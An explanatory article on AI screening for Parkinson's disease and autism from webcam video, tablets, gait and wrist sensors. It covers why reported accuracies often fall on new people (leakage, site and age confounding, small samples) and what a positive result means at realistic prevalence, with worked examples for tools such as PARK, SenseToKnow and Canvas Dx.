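For Parkinson's, most of the evidence comes from a group at the University of Rochester. People take its online test, called PARK, in front of a webcam. They tap finger and thumb together ten times, smile three times with a neutral face in between, and read aloud a sentence containing every letter of the alphabet. Parkinson's can slow the taps, stiffen the face and slur speech. The researchers left out walking because it needs space and could lead to falls.

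The software in *Validation of remote multimodal AI screening for Parkinson disease across diverse settings* (Islam, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) calculates 130 features from the taps, such as their speed and width, and 42 from the smile, such as the strength of facial movements. A general-purpose speech model turns the spoken sentence into 1,024 numbers. A small neural network for each task then estimates the probability of Parkinson's.

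The software measures the uncertainty of each estimate by repeating it many times with random parts of the network switched off. If the results for a task vary widely, that task counts for less in the combined score. The software can leave a case unclassified when the range of combined scores includes both possible classifications.

The researchers gathered usable recordings from 1,865 people, 670 of whom had Parkinson's. Of those, 380 had a clinically confirmed diagnosis and 290 reported their own. The team tested the finished model on three groups:

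| Test group | People | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held back from the six studies used for training | 124 | 80.2% | 86.5% | 71.2% |
| New participants at a Parkinson's wellness centre in Ohio, supervised | 87 | 80.2% | 85.7% | 73.8% |
| New participants at home across the United States, unsupervised | 66 | 80.6% | 83.3% | 78.4% |

The AUC was between 0.85 and 0.87 in all three. These consistent results are encouraging and are better evidence than cross-validation on a single dataset. The Ohio group is the weaker of the two outside tests because the same centre supplied some of the training data, though from other people. The home test is closer to real use, and a specialist confirmed each Parkinson's diagnosis. But it had only 66 participants, which gives a margin of error of about nine points, and the same team ran it.

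Participants without Parkinson's had no known movement disorder, so these tests do not show whether PARK can distinguish Parkinson's from essential tremor or other forms of parkinsonism. The tests also do not show that PARK can detect Parkinson's before a doctor does, because the participants who had it were already diagnosed.

Only 915 of the 1,865 people provided usable videos of all three tasks, and the accuracy figures cover only people who did. The rest skipped a task or made a recording that failed the quality checks. A screening service would have to ask such people to try again or send them to a doctor without a result.

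The group has also tested smiles alone. *AI-Enabled Parkinson’s Disease Screening Using Smile Videos* (Adnan, Islam and colleagues, 2025) reports an accuracy of about 88%. According to This Week Health's *NEJM Study*, 391 of the 1,452 participants had Parkinson's, so calling everyone healthy would have been 73% accurate. The same guess would have been right less than half the time in PARK's first test group, where more than half of the recordings came from people with Parkinson's. The 88% is therefore no evidence that a smile works better than all three tasks together.

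The smile model performed about as well on participants in Bangladesh, except for a lower positive predictive value, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Machine learning models effectively screened for Parkinson's disease using smile videos*. This could simply be because a smaller share of the people tested there had Parkinson's.

Another team's *Remote Evaluation of Parkinson's Disease Using a Conventional Webcam and Artificial Intelligence* analyzes hand movements and reports "very high diagnostic accuracy". However, the team enrolled only 42 patients and presents the study as a proof of concept.

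The Rochester group has since tried general-purpose video models, which learn from huge collections of ordinary footage. Islam, Hossain and colleagues (2026) left seven such models unchanged and trained only a small classifier on their output (*Benchmarking Video Foundation Models for Remote Parkinson's Disease Screening*). They used 32,847 videos of 1,888 people doing 16 tasks and tested the classifier on people who were not in the training data.

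Turning the palm up and down gave the best result, with an AUC of 0.853, a specificity of 90.3% and a sensitivity of 56.2%. Finger tapping gave the worst, with an AUC of 0.764, a sensitivity of 43.2% and an accuracy of 73%. The published figures imply that about 70% of the people in the finger-tapping test did not have Parkinson's, so calling everyone healthy would have been almost as accurate.

The researchers blame the low sensitivity partly on poorly chosen thresholds, but they also suspect that these models miss small, fast movements. PARK's software measures the taps directly, which may work better when the sign is a slight slowing or shrinking of a movement.

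### What general-purpose models change

Until recently, detecting autism or Parkinson's from video required recordings of many people with a known diagnosis and engineers who could train a model on them. General-purpose video models remove part of that work, because a small classifier can use their output. Language models can remove all of it, because someone with a video and access to Gemini can pay a few cents to ask whether the person in it has autism or Parkinson's.

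This could make it practical for clinics to rate every video that families send in. A clinician could check the model's answer to each question about a child's behaviour, which is easier than checking a single unexplained probability. But the best results so far required specialist knowledge. Honarmand and colleagues needed clinicians to rate the 400 training videos, and without those ratings the model missed 33 of the 49 autistic children.

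Fine-tuning is also much easier than building a model from scratch. Honarmand and colleagues did it through a commercial cloud service, so an organisation with a few hundred rated videos could do the same. Newer models may need less fine-tuning, since accuracy on the YouTube videos rose quickly from one version of Gemini to the next.

Home video is just as convenient for people with no medical purpose. The University of Rochester has promoted the idea that software could analyse the short clips people record while taking selfies, which would provide data without asking them to perform a test. PARK's results come from people who followed instructions, and the autism results come from children, so neither is a good guide to how accurately a model would classify an adult from other footage, such as a recorded job interview.

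A person who asks a language model for a diagnosis is also unlikely to find out how often it is wrong. Researchers who train a classifier can measure its errors on recordings they have set aside of people with known diagnoses. Someone who only writes a prompt has nothing to check the answer against, and the model may give a fluent explanation even when its answer is wrong.

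## Why do high accuracies often fail to hold for new people?

When researchers test a model, they usually test it on people from the dataset they used to build it. Of the 264 Parkinson's studies that Pinto Neto and Pinho reviewed, only 20 (7.6%) tested a model on people from a different cohort, site or dataset. The median accuracy of 95.3% therefore mostly measures how well models classify people from the same study as the training group.

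Ten of the 20 studies gave figures that allow a direct comparison:

| Data | Measure | Same dataset | New dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | Accuracy | 96.4% | 98.2% |
| Brain waves (EEG) | Accuracy | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Several types combined | Accuracy | 97.5% | 96.2% and 95.8% |
| EEG | Accuracy | 92.5% | 90.2% |
| EEG | Accuracy | 99.4% | 95.3% |
| Brain scans | Accuracy | 96.0% | 67.0% |
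| Handwriting | Balanced accuracy | about 82% | 38–65% |
| Voice | AUC | 0.89 | 0.77–0.82 |
| Voice | AUC | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Body fluids | AUC | 0.83 | 0.72 |

Performance fell in eight of the ten results. Five of the six plain accuracies changed by less than five percentage points, while the sixth fell by 29 points when the researchers tried their model on 40 brain scans from another dataset. Ten results are too few to estimate a typical fall, and researchers whose models failed elsewhere may not have published those results.

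None of the ten used gait, mouse movements or home video. The handwriting researchers tested the model on people who wrote in one language after training it on people who wrote in the others, and repeated this for each language. On some languages, its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was no better than the 50% expected from guessing. Two gait studies did test across the three original studies in the PhysioNet recordings, but they did not report the results separately.

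### Why two reviews disagree about bias

Pinto Neto and Pinho rated 259 of the 264 studies (98.1%) at high risk of bias and none at low risk. The number is partly so high because they adapted PROBAST, a standard checklist for prediction studies, to fail any study without an external test. When they dropped that item, 215 studies (81.4%) were still at high risk, and the risk for the other 49 was unclear.

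These percentages come from a selection of the field's papers. The search left 2,046 relevant records, too many to read in full, so Pinto Neto and Pinho mostly took up to 50 for each type of data, choosing those with the most citations per year. They found that the median of the highest accuracies reported in abstracts was similar for the chosen papers (96.7%) and the 1,669 they left out (95.8%), so the selection doesn't seem to have exaggerated accuracy much. But abstracts rarely show how carefully researchers ran a study, so the bias ratings could differ for the papers they left out.

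Zhang and colleagues also used PROBAST in their 2025 review and rated 28 of 117 studies at low risk. The external-validation item cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Pinto Neto and Pinho found no low-risk studies even without it.

Sample size explains some of the rest. Under Pinto Neto and Pinho's rule, a study fails if it has fewer than 50 people, or fewer than 20 in its smaller group. A deep-learning model that works from raw data needs at least 500 people. One of Zhang and colleagues' 28 low-risk studies would fail this rule because it reports 99.3% accuracy on brain recordings from only 31 people.

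Missing information explains much of what remains. To be rated low risk overall, a study had to do well on every part of the checklist, including how doctors had diagnosed the patients. Pinto Neto and Pinho rated that part "unclear" for 81.4% of studies, while Zhang and colleagues rated it good for all 28 of theirs. Without the items on sample size and external validation, Pinto Neto and Pinho would have rated one study low risk, 144 unclear and 119 high risk.

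The stricter ratings are more useful for judging whether a model's accuracy will hold elsewhere. But a study can be rated at high risk of bias just because nobody has tested its model on new people, so these ratings don't mean that 98% of the models are bad.

### When the same person is in the training and test data

Leakage between recordings can make a useless model look excellent. Suppose 20 people with Parkinson's and 20 without it each draw ten spirals, and a model cannot detect Parkinson's but is good at recognising a person's drawing style. For each new drawing, the model finds the most similar drawing in the training data and gives the diagnosis of the person who drew that one.

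1. The researchers divide the 400 drawings at random, with 320 for training and 80 for testing. On average, each person has eight drawings in the training data and two in the test data.
2. The model matches 95% of the test drawings to the right person, so it gets all of those diagnoses right.
3. It matches the other 5% to one of the 39 other people. Nineteen of them have the same diagnosis as the person who made the drawing, so about half of these answers are right by luck. The accuracy is 0.95 + 0.05 × 19/39, or 97.4%.
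4. The researchers then use a subject-level split, training on 32 people and testing on the other eight, with half of each group having Parkinson's. Now the model can only match each test drawing to a stranger. Half of the strangers have Parkinson's, so accuracy falls to about 50%.

The 97.4% is a correct estimate of how the model would do on more drawings by the same 40 people, but the researchers already know those people's diagnoses.

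Cavallo, Romeo and colleagues (2021) found a similar result in real data in *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*. They recorded 20 autistic and 20 typically developing children, matched for age, IQ and height, as each reached for a bottle 40 times. Their model classified every movement correctly as autistic or typically developing when the 1,600 movements were split at random between training and testing. Accuracy was 75% when all of a child's movements were kept on the same side of the split. That is still better than chance, but with 40 children the margin of error is about 13 points either way. Another model identified which child had made each movement, also without error.

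Leakage caused problems even when the final test was sound. In one version of the analysis, Cavallo and colleagues used random splits only to choose the model's settings, then tested the model on new children. Accuracy was 58%, no better than chance, because the random splits had led to settings that worked well for recognising individual children.

Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, devised a way to measure how much a model relies on recognising individuals. They shuffled the diagnoses among the participants, giving all of a person's recordings the same random label. A model can't learn to detect Parkinson's from random labels, so the AUC should be about 0.5 unless the model is recognising people.

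On voice recordings from 22 smartphone users, the AUC was typically around 0.95 with shuffled labels and no higher with the true ones, so the model had learned to recognise people and had learned little or nothing about Parkinson's. On finger-tapping data from 22 users, the model also recognised people, but the AUC was higher with the true labels than with most of the shuffled ones, so it had learned something about the disease as well. The problem shrank as the number of participants grew, because individuals became harder to tell apart.

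Studies often split recordings at random rather than by person. Chaibub Neto and colleagues cite a survey in which 28 of 62 papers that used repeated measurements for diagnosis had split them by recording. In Pinto Neto and Pinho's sample, 46 studies reported the number of recordings or images but gave no usable number of people. Only four of the 30 handwriting studies that Gorce and Jacquier-Bret pooled explicitly kept each person's data together.

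The PhysioNet walks show the effect in gait. *Region-Specific Information-Theoretic Feature Representation of Wearable Plantar Insole Signals for Parkinson's Disease* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed them in several ways. Treating each walking cycle as a separate case gave an accuracy of 96.7%, and treating each walk as one gave 93.4%. Keeping all of a person's walks together lowered the accuracy to 84.8%.

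Some models do better than that even when each person's data is kept together in the split. *Digital Gait Biomarkers for Parkinson's Disease* reports average AUCs above 0.93 under this condition for three neural networks that analysed forces under the feet. So although leakage inflates many results in gait research, it does not account for all of the apparent difference between patients and healthy people.

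### Leakage before the split

*Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (Datta and Miranda Soberanis, November 2026) measured two kinds of leakage in an audit. The audit used voice and blood data, so it is only indirect evidence about walking or drawing, but both kinds of leakage can occur with any signal.

The voice data came from 32 people, with six or seven recordings each. The same model's AUC was 0.892 when the recordings were split at random, but 0.693 with a subject-level split. The audit also found that, under a subject-level split, models that estimate the severity of a patient's Parkinson's from the voice did no better than giving every new patient the average severity.

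The blood data came from 59 people with one sample each, so no person could be in both the training and test sets. Each sample contained 22,277 measurements of gene activity. More than 1,000 of these would differ between patients and healthy people at the usual 5% significance level even if none were related to Parkinson's.

Datta and Miranda Soberanis picked the 50 measurements that differed most between the diagnostic groups. The AUC was 0.998 when they picked them using all 59 people before splitting them into training and test groups, but 0.711 when they used only the training group. The first score was inflated because the test group's diagnoses had helped determine which measurements the model used. Picking measurements by how much they varied, without looking at the diagnoses, caused no inflation.

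Gait, handwriting and tablet studies rarely have thousands of features, but many have more features than people, as Anzulewicz and colleagues' study of tablet games did. Researchers who select features using everyone's diagnoses can inflate accuracy in the same way, even if they then split the participants correctly into training and test groups.

### Age, site and device

A subject-level split stops a model from recognising individuals, but the patients in a dataset often differ from the healthy people in more than their disease. If they are older, a model can learn to recognise signs of age. The split will not reveal this, because the patients in the test group are older too.

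In the NewHandPD drawing dataset, the patients' average age is 58 and the healthy people's is 44, according to Zhang and colleagues. If ages in both groups follow a bell curve, age alone would separate them with an AUC of about 0.79. Voices also change with age, and Shukla, Naliyatthaliyazchayil and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening*, warn that an age difference between groups can produce high accuracy by itself. Differences in equipment can have the same effect, as in the mouse-tracing study where people with Parkinson's were much more likely to use a Mac.

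The October 2026 study of WearGait-PD by Sifat and colleagues is the clearest example of a careful split that was not enough. They used pressure-sensitive mat readings from 133 people and kept each person on one side of every split, but two of the three sites had supplied only one group. One Johns Hopkins site supplied 49 patients and the other supplied 49 people without Parkinson's. Seattle supplied 16 patients and 19 people without Parkinson's.

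The site alone predicted the diagnosis better than gait did because most patients and people without the disease came from different sites. This group has 4,420 possible pairs of one patient and one person without the disease. In all but 304, the two people came from different sites, and anyone who knew the sites could tell which person in those pairs was the patient.

The model did not receive the name of the site, but the gait measurements contained much of that information. Among patients only, they distinguished Johns Hopkins from Seattle with an AUC of 0.956. The sites had used the same equipment and procedures, so the difference may lie in the people they recruited. For example, those without Parkinson's averaged 79 years old at Johns Hopkins and 68 in Seattle. When Sifat and colleagues added 159 gait measurements to a model that already used each person's site, age and sex, the model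 did not improve.

The results were much worse when the site could not help:

| Test | AUC at usual pace | AUC when hurrying |
|---|---|---|
| All sites together | 0.882 | 0.835 |
| Trained and tested in Seattle | 0.668 | 0.506 |
| Trained at Johns Hopkins, tested in Seattle | 0.576 | 0.487 |

The Seattle tests included only about 35 people. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.668 runs from 0.477 to 0.836, so the true figure could be anything from chance to fairly good. Sifat and colleagues conclude only that the pooled figure cannot show how much gait reveals about Parkinson's, not that gait reveals nothing. They recommend testing how well site, age and sex alone predict the diagnosis, and reporting results separately for each site that has both groups.

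Such checks can also support a result. Datta and Miranda Soberanis found that their blood data also differed between two recruitment waves, one of which was almost entirely patients. But among 36 people from the balanced wave, half of them patients, the AUC was still 0.838.

### Small samples and the best of many models

Most of these studies are small. Among the 218 studies in Pinto Neto and Pinho's sample that gave a usable count, the median was 105 people. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) cites a review of 65 studies that used smartphones to monitor health, where the median was 52 people. If a model is right about 90% of 52 people, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way.

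Smaller studies tend to report higher accuracies. Chance alone should not cause this, because it would make their estimates too low as often as too high. Pinto Neto and Pinho found a weak correlation of −0.22 between accuracy and sample size. It was stronger (−0.38) among studies that used cross-validation and absent among those that held back one part of the data for testing. This fits the idea that researchers with small samples tend to adjust their models until cross-validation gives a good result, though the two groups of studies may differ in other ways.

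In *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern in autism research, where studies with fewer participants reported higher accuracy in distinguishing autistic from non-autistic people. Their simulations showed that ordinary cross-validation can produce strongly biased results.

Trying many models on the same people and picking the best adds to the bias. Suppose a team tests 20 models on 50 people, and each model would classify 80% of people correctly in the long run. If the models' mistakes were unrelated, the best of the 20 would score about 90% on average, by luck. Real models tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller, but all of it would still disappear on new people. Pinto Neto and Pinho took the best model from each study, so their median of 95.3% includes this kind of luck.

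Some published results are hard to obtain again even with the same data. Zhang and colleagues tried to reproduce five models, including the gait model whose specificity fell so sharply:

| Data | Published accuracy | Accuracy when repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | 100% | 100% |
| Gait | 95.2% | 87.1% |
| Handwriting (meanders, larger training set) | 92.2% | 79.4% |
| EEG | 98% | 62.4% |
| Brain scans | 90.4% | 56.7% |

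Zhang and colleagues count the handwriting result as reproducible because it depends on how the data happen to be split. But a result that depends so much on the split is a poor guide to performance on new people. They had to write their own code for the EEG and brain-scan models from the published descriptions, so missing details may explain some of the gap.

The one perfect score came from a voice test in which all 28 people had Parkinson's, so a program that always answered "Parkinson's" would also have scored 100%.

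### Comparison groups that are too easy

A model's specificity depends on which people without the condition it is tested on. Suppose a model correctly rules out Parkinson's in 95% of healthy people but only 50% of people with another movement disorder, such as essential tremor. A study that compares Parkinson's patients with healthy volunteers will report a specificity of 95%. In a clinic where 60% of the people without Parkinson's have another movement disorder and the rest are healthy, the same model's specificity will be 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 50%, or 68%, even if the study had no data leakage.

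Accuracy can also be misleadingly high because the patients tested are easy to detect. Almost all the studies in Pinto Neto and Pinho's sample tested people who already had a diagnosis, whose signs had been clear enough for a doctor to recognise. Of the 264 papers, 84 mention people at a stage before diagnosis, but mostly as a reason for doing the research. None of the review's summary figures measures how well a model would detect these people.

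External validation does not show that a model works for other kinds of people if the new dataset has the same kind of participants as the original, as it did in the University of Rochester's webcam tests. The accuracy of about 80% in those tests is not evidence of how well the model would work for patients in a clinic's waiting room, or for the general population, where Parkinson's is rare and false alarms are therefore a much bigger problem.

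### Uncertain labels

Readers have little reason to trust the labels in most papers. In Pinto Neto and Pinho's sample, 161 studies (61%) did not state how the patients' Parkinson's was diagnosed. Another 58 described a doctor's diagnosis without naming the criteria, and only 45 named them. The problem is worst in public datasets. Pinto Neto and Pinho are especially sceptical of several models that sorted brain scans from the website Kaggle into Alzheimer's, Parkinson's and healthy with more than 98% accuracy, because nobody has properly documented where those scans came from.

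Consistent labelling errors can also make a model look more accurate than it is. If doctors at one hospital rarely diagnosed Parkinson's in people without a tremor, a model that relied on tremor would match their diagnoses almost every time. It would miss patients without a tremor at a hospital whose doctors did diagnose such patients.

### What reviews of autism models find

Reviewers of autism research describe many of the same faults. *Machine learning and deep learning applied to EEG and fNIRS*, a review of models that use brain activity, found that several studies had split their data by sample rather than by person, and that few had tested models on separate participants. This evidence applies only by analogy to video and movement, where Cavallo and colleagues measured the effect directly. In *Artificial intelligence for detecting autism spectrum disorder*, Wang, Luo and Wen (2026)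 accepted only studies whose results they could extract or reconstruct for independent participants or cases, to avoid counting recordings as people.

*Emerging information technologies across the autism service and prevention continuum* reports that accuracies from small, carefully chosen datasets fall when the tools are tested on data from other sources. Consistent with this, the tablet games and Gemini's classifications of home videos both did much worse in later, harder tests. Comparison groups are also a weakness. *Artificial intelligence for tracking social behaviours* notes that few researchers have tested these tools in clinics on people with a range of other developmental and psychiatric conditions.

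Accuracy may also change if a model works better for some groups than others and the new people include a different mix of those groups. Suppose a model recognises 90% of autistic boys but 60% of autistic girls. Its sensitivity will be 84% in a study where four in five of the autistic children are boys, but 75% in a group with equal numbers of autistic boys and girls. Readers who see only the 84% figure also can't tell that the model is much worse at recognising autistic girls.

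Few studies report enough to check whether accuracy differs between groups of people. *Artificial intelligence for tracking social behaviours* had too little data to test whether accuracy varied with ethnicity, age or IQ. *Artificial-intelligence–based developmental screening for pre-school children (ages 3–6)* found that results for separate groups were the weakest part of the evidence on the tools it reviewed. Of those tools, only the tablet app SenseToKnow had explicitly reported results showing stable accuracy across sex, race and ethnicity. For Canvas Dx, which is already in clinical use, the review found some information on race and ethnicity but no accuracy figures for each group.

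Small studies often cannot measure these differences. Cavallo and colleagues studied 20 autistic children, including only two girls, so misclassifying one of them would change the sensitivity for girls by 50 percentage points.

Larger samples of girls would help only if their diagnoses were right. *Artificial intelligence, autism care, and health equity* reports that clinicians often diagnose girls and women later and less consistently than boys and men, partly because some mask their difficulties and the standard tests are less sensitive to how autism appears in them. A study's "non-autistic" group may therefore include some autistic girls. If a model also misses these girls, the study will count its errors as correct.

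## What does a positive result mean for someone in the general population?

Someone whom a screening test has flagged will want to know how likely they are to have the condition. The formula for that probability, the positive predictive value, combines the test's sensitivity and specificity with prevalence, the share of the tested group who have the condition:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

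The top of the fraction is the share of everyone tested who are true positives. The bottom adds the false positives.

Suppose 10,000 older adults take a test for Parkinson's with a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, and 1% of them have the disease.

1. Of the 100 people with Parkinson's, the test flags 95 and misses 5.
2. Of the 9,900 people without it, the test wrongly flags 5%, or 495.
3. Of the 590 flagged people, 95 have Parkinson's, or 16%.

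If researchers gave the same test to 5,000 patients and 5,000 healthy people, it would flag 4,750 of the patients and 250 of the healthy people, so 95% of those flagged would have the disease. That share is higher than in the general population only because the study has one healthy person for each patient, instead of 99.

The table applies the same test to groups with different prevalences. Allerhand and colleagues used the 0.3% figure for Parkinson's. For autism, Sohl, Linstead and colleagues (2025) report in *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device* that one in 31 American eight-year-olds, or about 3%, has a diagnosis.

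| Group tested | Prevalence | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| General population, for Parkinson's | 0.3% | 5% |
| Older adults in the example | 1% | 16% |
| American children, for autism | 3% | 37% |
| Study with equal groups | 50% | 95% |

When a condition is rare, predictive value depends far more on specificity than on sensitivity. Among the older adults, raising sensitivity to 100% would increase the predictive value only from 16.1% to 16.8%. For half of the flagged people to have Parkinson's, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 1%. Youngmann and colleagues assumed roughly that rate when they estimated a predictive value of 25% for search-engine users, but they expected to miss more than half of the people with the disease at that threshold.

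Few of the tools described so far reach 95% on both measures when researchers test them on new people. At the accuracy the webcam test PARK achieved in people's homes, fewer than 4% of the older adults it flagged would have Parkinson's.

A flag can still be useful. In the example, it raises a person's probability of having Parkinson's from 1% to 16%, which may be a good reason to see a neurologist. If the 590 flagged people then took a second test that was just as accurate and made unrelated errors, it would flag about 90 people with Parkinson's and 25 without it, a predictive value of 78%. In practice the errors would overlap, because someone with essential tremor might be flagged by both tests.

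### SenseToKnow: toddlers at a routine check-up

Most studies start with people who already have a diagnosis. *Early detection of autism using digital behavioral phenotyping* (Perochon, Di Martino and colleagues, 2023) enrolled 475 children aged 17 to 36 months at check-ups in four Duke University clinics and tested the tablet app SenseToKnow on them before anyone knew which were autistic.

Each child sat on a parent's lap for about ten minutes, watching short films and playing a bubble-popping game on an iPad. The camera recorded the child's gaze, face, head movements and blinking, and whether the child turned when an examiner called their name. Software reduced the recording and the child's touches on the screen to 23 measurements, which a classifier combined.

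Parents also completed the M-CHAT-R/F, the questionnaire that American doctors commonly use to screen toddlers for autism. A psychologist who did not know the app's result assessed any child who screened positive on the questionnaire or whose parent or doctor was worried. The researchers followed the children's medical records until age four. In total, 49 children had an autism diagnosis, 98 had a developmental or language delay without autism, and the researchers counted the other 328 as neurotypical.

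The app flagged 43 of the 49 autistic children, a sensitivity of 87.8%. It cleared 265 of the 328 neurotypical children, a specificity of 80.8%, and wrongly flagged the other 63. Of the 106 children it flagged, 43 were autistic, which gives the reported positive predictive value of 40.6%.

That calculation leaves out the 98 children with delays, whom a real screening programme would also test. With them included, sensitivity was 81.6%, specificity was 80.5% and the predictive value was 32.5%.

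Prevalence makes a bigger difference. The predictive value of 40.6% comes from a study of 377 children, 13% of whom were autistic, perhaps partly because worried parents were more willing to take part. At a prevalence of 3%, the predictive value is (0.878 × 0.03) / (0.878 × 0.03 + 0.192 × 0.97), or about 12%. That means seven false alarms for each autistic child found, compared with about one and a half in the study. Perochon and colleagues report a value of 8.8% at a prevalence of 2%, but in a results table and not in the abstract. *Ensemble Modeling of Multiple Physical Indicators to Dynamically Phenotype Autism Spectrum Disorder* later repeated the 40.6% without adjustment.

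The unadjusted figure also makes the app look better than the questionnaire. Perochon and colleagues compare that figure with a predictive value of 14.6% for the M-CHAT/F, which comes from a study of more than 25,000 children in ordinary primary care, where autism was much rarer than in their sample. The next table compares the tests at the same autism rate by applying their published sensitivities and specificities to 10,000 toddlers, of whom 300 are autistic. It includes an eye-tracking test that Perochon and colleagues also describe.

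| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Autistic children flagged | Other children flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenseToKnow | 81.6% | 80.5% | 245 | 1,892 | 11% |
| M-CHAT/F in primary care | 39.0% | 95.0% | 117 | 485 | 19% |
| Eye tracking | 17.0% | 98.0% | 51 | 194 | 21% |

SenseToKnow has the lowest predictive value of the three. It finds twice as many autistic children as the questionnaire, but it also raises about four times as many false alarms. Whether it is the better tool depends on what happens to the children it flags.

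Combining the app with the questionnaire raised the predictive value to 63.4% in the study, or 19.7% at a prevalence of 2%. But the researchers had used the questionnaire to help decide which children were neurotypical, and 325 of the 328 children in that group had a negative result on it. Adding it to the app was therefore almost certain to reduce false alarms.

SenseToKnow's specificity also differed by race. It was 82.7% for White children and 53.6% for Black children. Only 28 neurotypical Black children took part, so the figure for Black children has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, but even the top of that range is well below the figure for White children. The app's sensitivity was stable across race, but a review of preschool screening tools wrongly described its accuracy as a whole that way.

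Perochon and colleagues measured accuracy by cross-validation within a single sample, and they call for a test on an independent group. *A Review of and Roadmap for Data Science and Machine Learning* does not include SenseToKnow in its list of tests with US market clearance. *AI-Enabled Technologies and Biomarker Analysis for the Early Identification of Autism* describes most home apps of this kind as screeners that help decide which children to refer first.

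### Canvas Dx: an authorised test that often gives no answer

Canvas Dx has a much higher predictive value, partly because it is meant for children whose development already worries a parent, carer or health professional. A doctor prescribes it for children aged 18 to 72 months. It combines a parent's questionnaire, a doctor's questionnaire and trained analysts' ratings of two home videos. The result is positive, negative or indeterminate.

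The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Canvas Dx in June 2021 under the name Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid. The agency then placed autism diagnosis aids for children in class II, a category of devices that must meet special requirements (FDA, 2022). The latest clearance, from April 2025, keeps the original restriction that doctors may use Canvas Dx only as one part of a diagnosis (FDA, 2025). The FDA has not authorised it for screening children nobody is worried about.

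The main evidence comes from Megerian, Dey and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism*. Some of the researchers worked for Cognoa, the manufacturer. They compared the results for 425 children with specialists' diagnoses, which the specialists made without seeing the results:

| Canvas Dx result | Autistic | Another developmental or behavioural condition | Neurotypical | Total |
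|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 15 | 0 | 78 |
| Indeterminate | 58 | 206 | 26 | 290 |
| Negative | 1 | 42 | 14 | 57 |
| Total | 122 | 263 | 40 | 425 |

Of the 78 children with a positive result, 63 were autistic, a positive predictive value of 80.8%. Only one of the 57 children with a negative result was autistic. But 68% of all the children tested got neither result, including almost half of the autistic ones. The published sensitivity of 98.4% and specificity of 78.9% cover only the 135 children who got a positive or negative result.

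Megerian and colleagues say that without the indeterminate option, sensitivity would fall to 51.6% and specificity to 18.5%. These figures are too low because they count every indeterminate result as a mistake. If the algorithm had to classify all 425 children, it would get some of the indeterminate cases right.

The 80.8% applies to a group in which 29% of the children were autistic. *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool* (Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu, 2026) reports results for Canvas Dx in 28 children at a specialist hospital clinic in Washington, DC. Sensitivity was 94% and specificity 80%, close to the trial's figures, but the predictive value was 94%. The formula gives a higher value here because 17 of the 22 children who got an answer were autistic, compared with 64 of the 135 in the trial. With so few children, though, one more false positive would have lowered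 the predictive value to 89%.

Canvas Dx has left a smaller share of children without an answer in later use than in the trial. It gave no answer for 47.5% of the 80 children in Sohl and colleagues' primary care study, 37% of the 254 real-world cases that *Digital Mental Health* describes, and 21% of the children in the Washington clinic. Every answer it gave in Sohl and colleagues' study agreed with the final diagnosis, but this is weaker evidence than the trial because the doctors used the Canvas Dx result when making their diagnosis. The specialists in Washington could also see the result.

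Future versions of Cognoa's algorithm may perform differently, because the 2025 clearance lets the company retrain it, change its thresholds and add questions under a plan agreed in advance, without applying again each time. The FDA document still gives the original trial's accuracy figures, and Cognoa did no new clinical testing for that application.

*A Review of and Roadmap for Data Science and Machine Learning* lists one other authorised autism test, EarliTec, which tracks the eyes of children aged 16 to 30 months in specialist clinics. EarliPoint Health (2026) was still marketing its eye-tracking technology as FDA-cleared in July 2026.

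### Wrist sensors and Parkinson's years before diagnosis

The best evidence on detecting Parkinson's before diagnosis comes from UK Biobank, a health study of more than 500,000 British volunteers. Between 2013 and 2015, about 100,000 of them wore a wrist sensor for a week. Researchers can now use health records to see who later developed the disease.

In *Wearable movement-tracking data identify Parkinson's disease years before clinical diagnosis* (2023), Schalkamp, Peall and colleagues trained models on these recordings and compared them with models based on genetics, lifestyle, blood tests or early symptoms. The UK Dementia Research Institute announced the results under the headline *Smart watches could detect Parkinson's up to seven years before hallmark symptoms* (2023).

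Pelicioni, Waller and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world gait changes preceding Parkinson’s disease diagnosis*, looked at walking in particular. Of 73,294 people who did not have Parkinson's when they wore the sensor, 314 later received a diagnosis. They had walked less than the others, and the difference was larger the closer they were to diagnosis:

| Group | People | Average steps a day |
|---|---|---|
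| No diagnosis by the end of the study | 72,980 | 6,370 |
| Diagnosis after 81–119 months | 81 | 5,585 |
| Diagnosis after 61–80 months | 77 | 5,397 |
| Diagnosis after 41–60 months | 78 | 4,719 |
| Diagnosis after 1–40 months | 78 | 4,043 |

Age explains part of these gaps, since the future patients averaged about 68 years old and the others 62. But step count and four other measures were still associated with a later diagnosis after Pelicioni and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. They conclude that changes in walking are detectable up to 6.8 years before diagnosis.

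Step count alone would still be a poor screening test. If step counts roughly follow a bell curve, about 39 of the 78 people closest to diagnosis walked fewer than 4,043 steps a day, as did about 19% of the people who never received a diagnosis, or nearly 14,000. A doctor who flagged everyone below that level would be correct for about one in 360 of them. Combining many measurements should do better, but the prevalence would be just as low, with only about one person in 1,000 diagnosed within 40 months.

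The early changes also differed from the signs of established disease. People who already had Parkinson's had less regular steps than healthy people, and a smaller share of their walks lasted over a minute. Some of the groups who were years from diagnosis had more regular steps and a larger share of long walks than healthy people. Nearly all the models described so far were trained on patients, so they could classify some early signs as healthy.

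UK Biobank volunteers may not represent the general population, since only about 6% of those invited joined. The wrist-sensor models remain research tools, and the UK DRI announcement says the findings "are not intended to replace existing methods of diagnosis".

### What an early flag is worth

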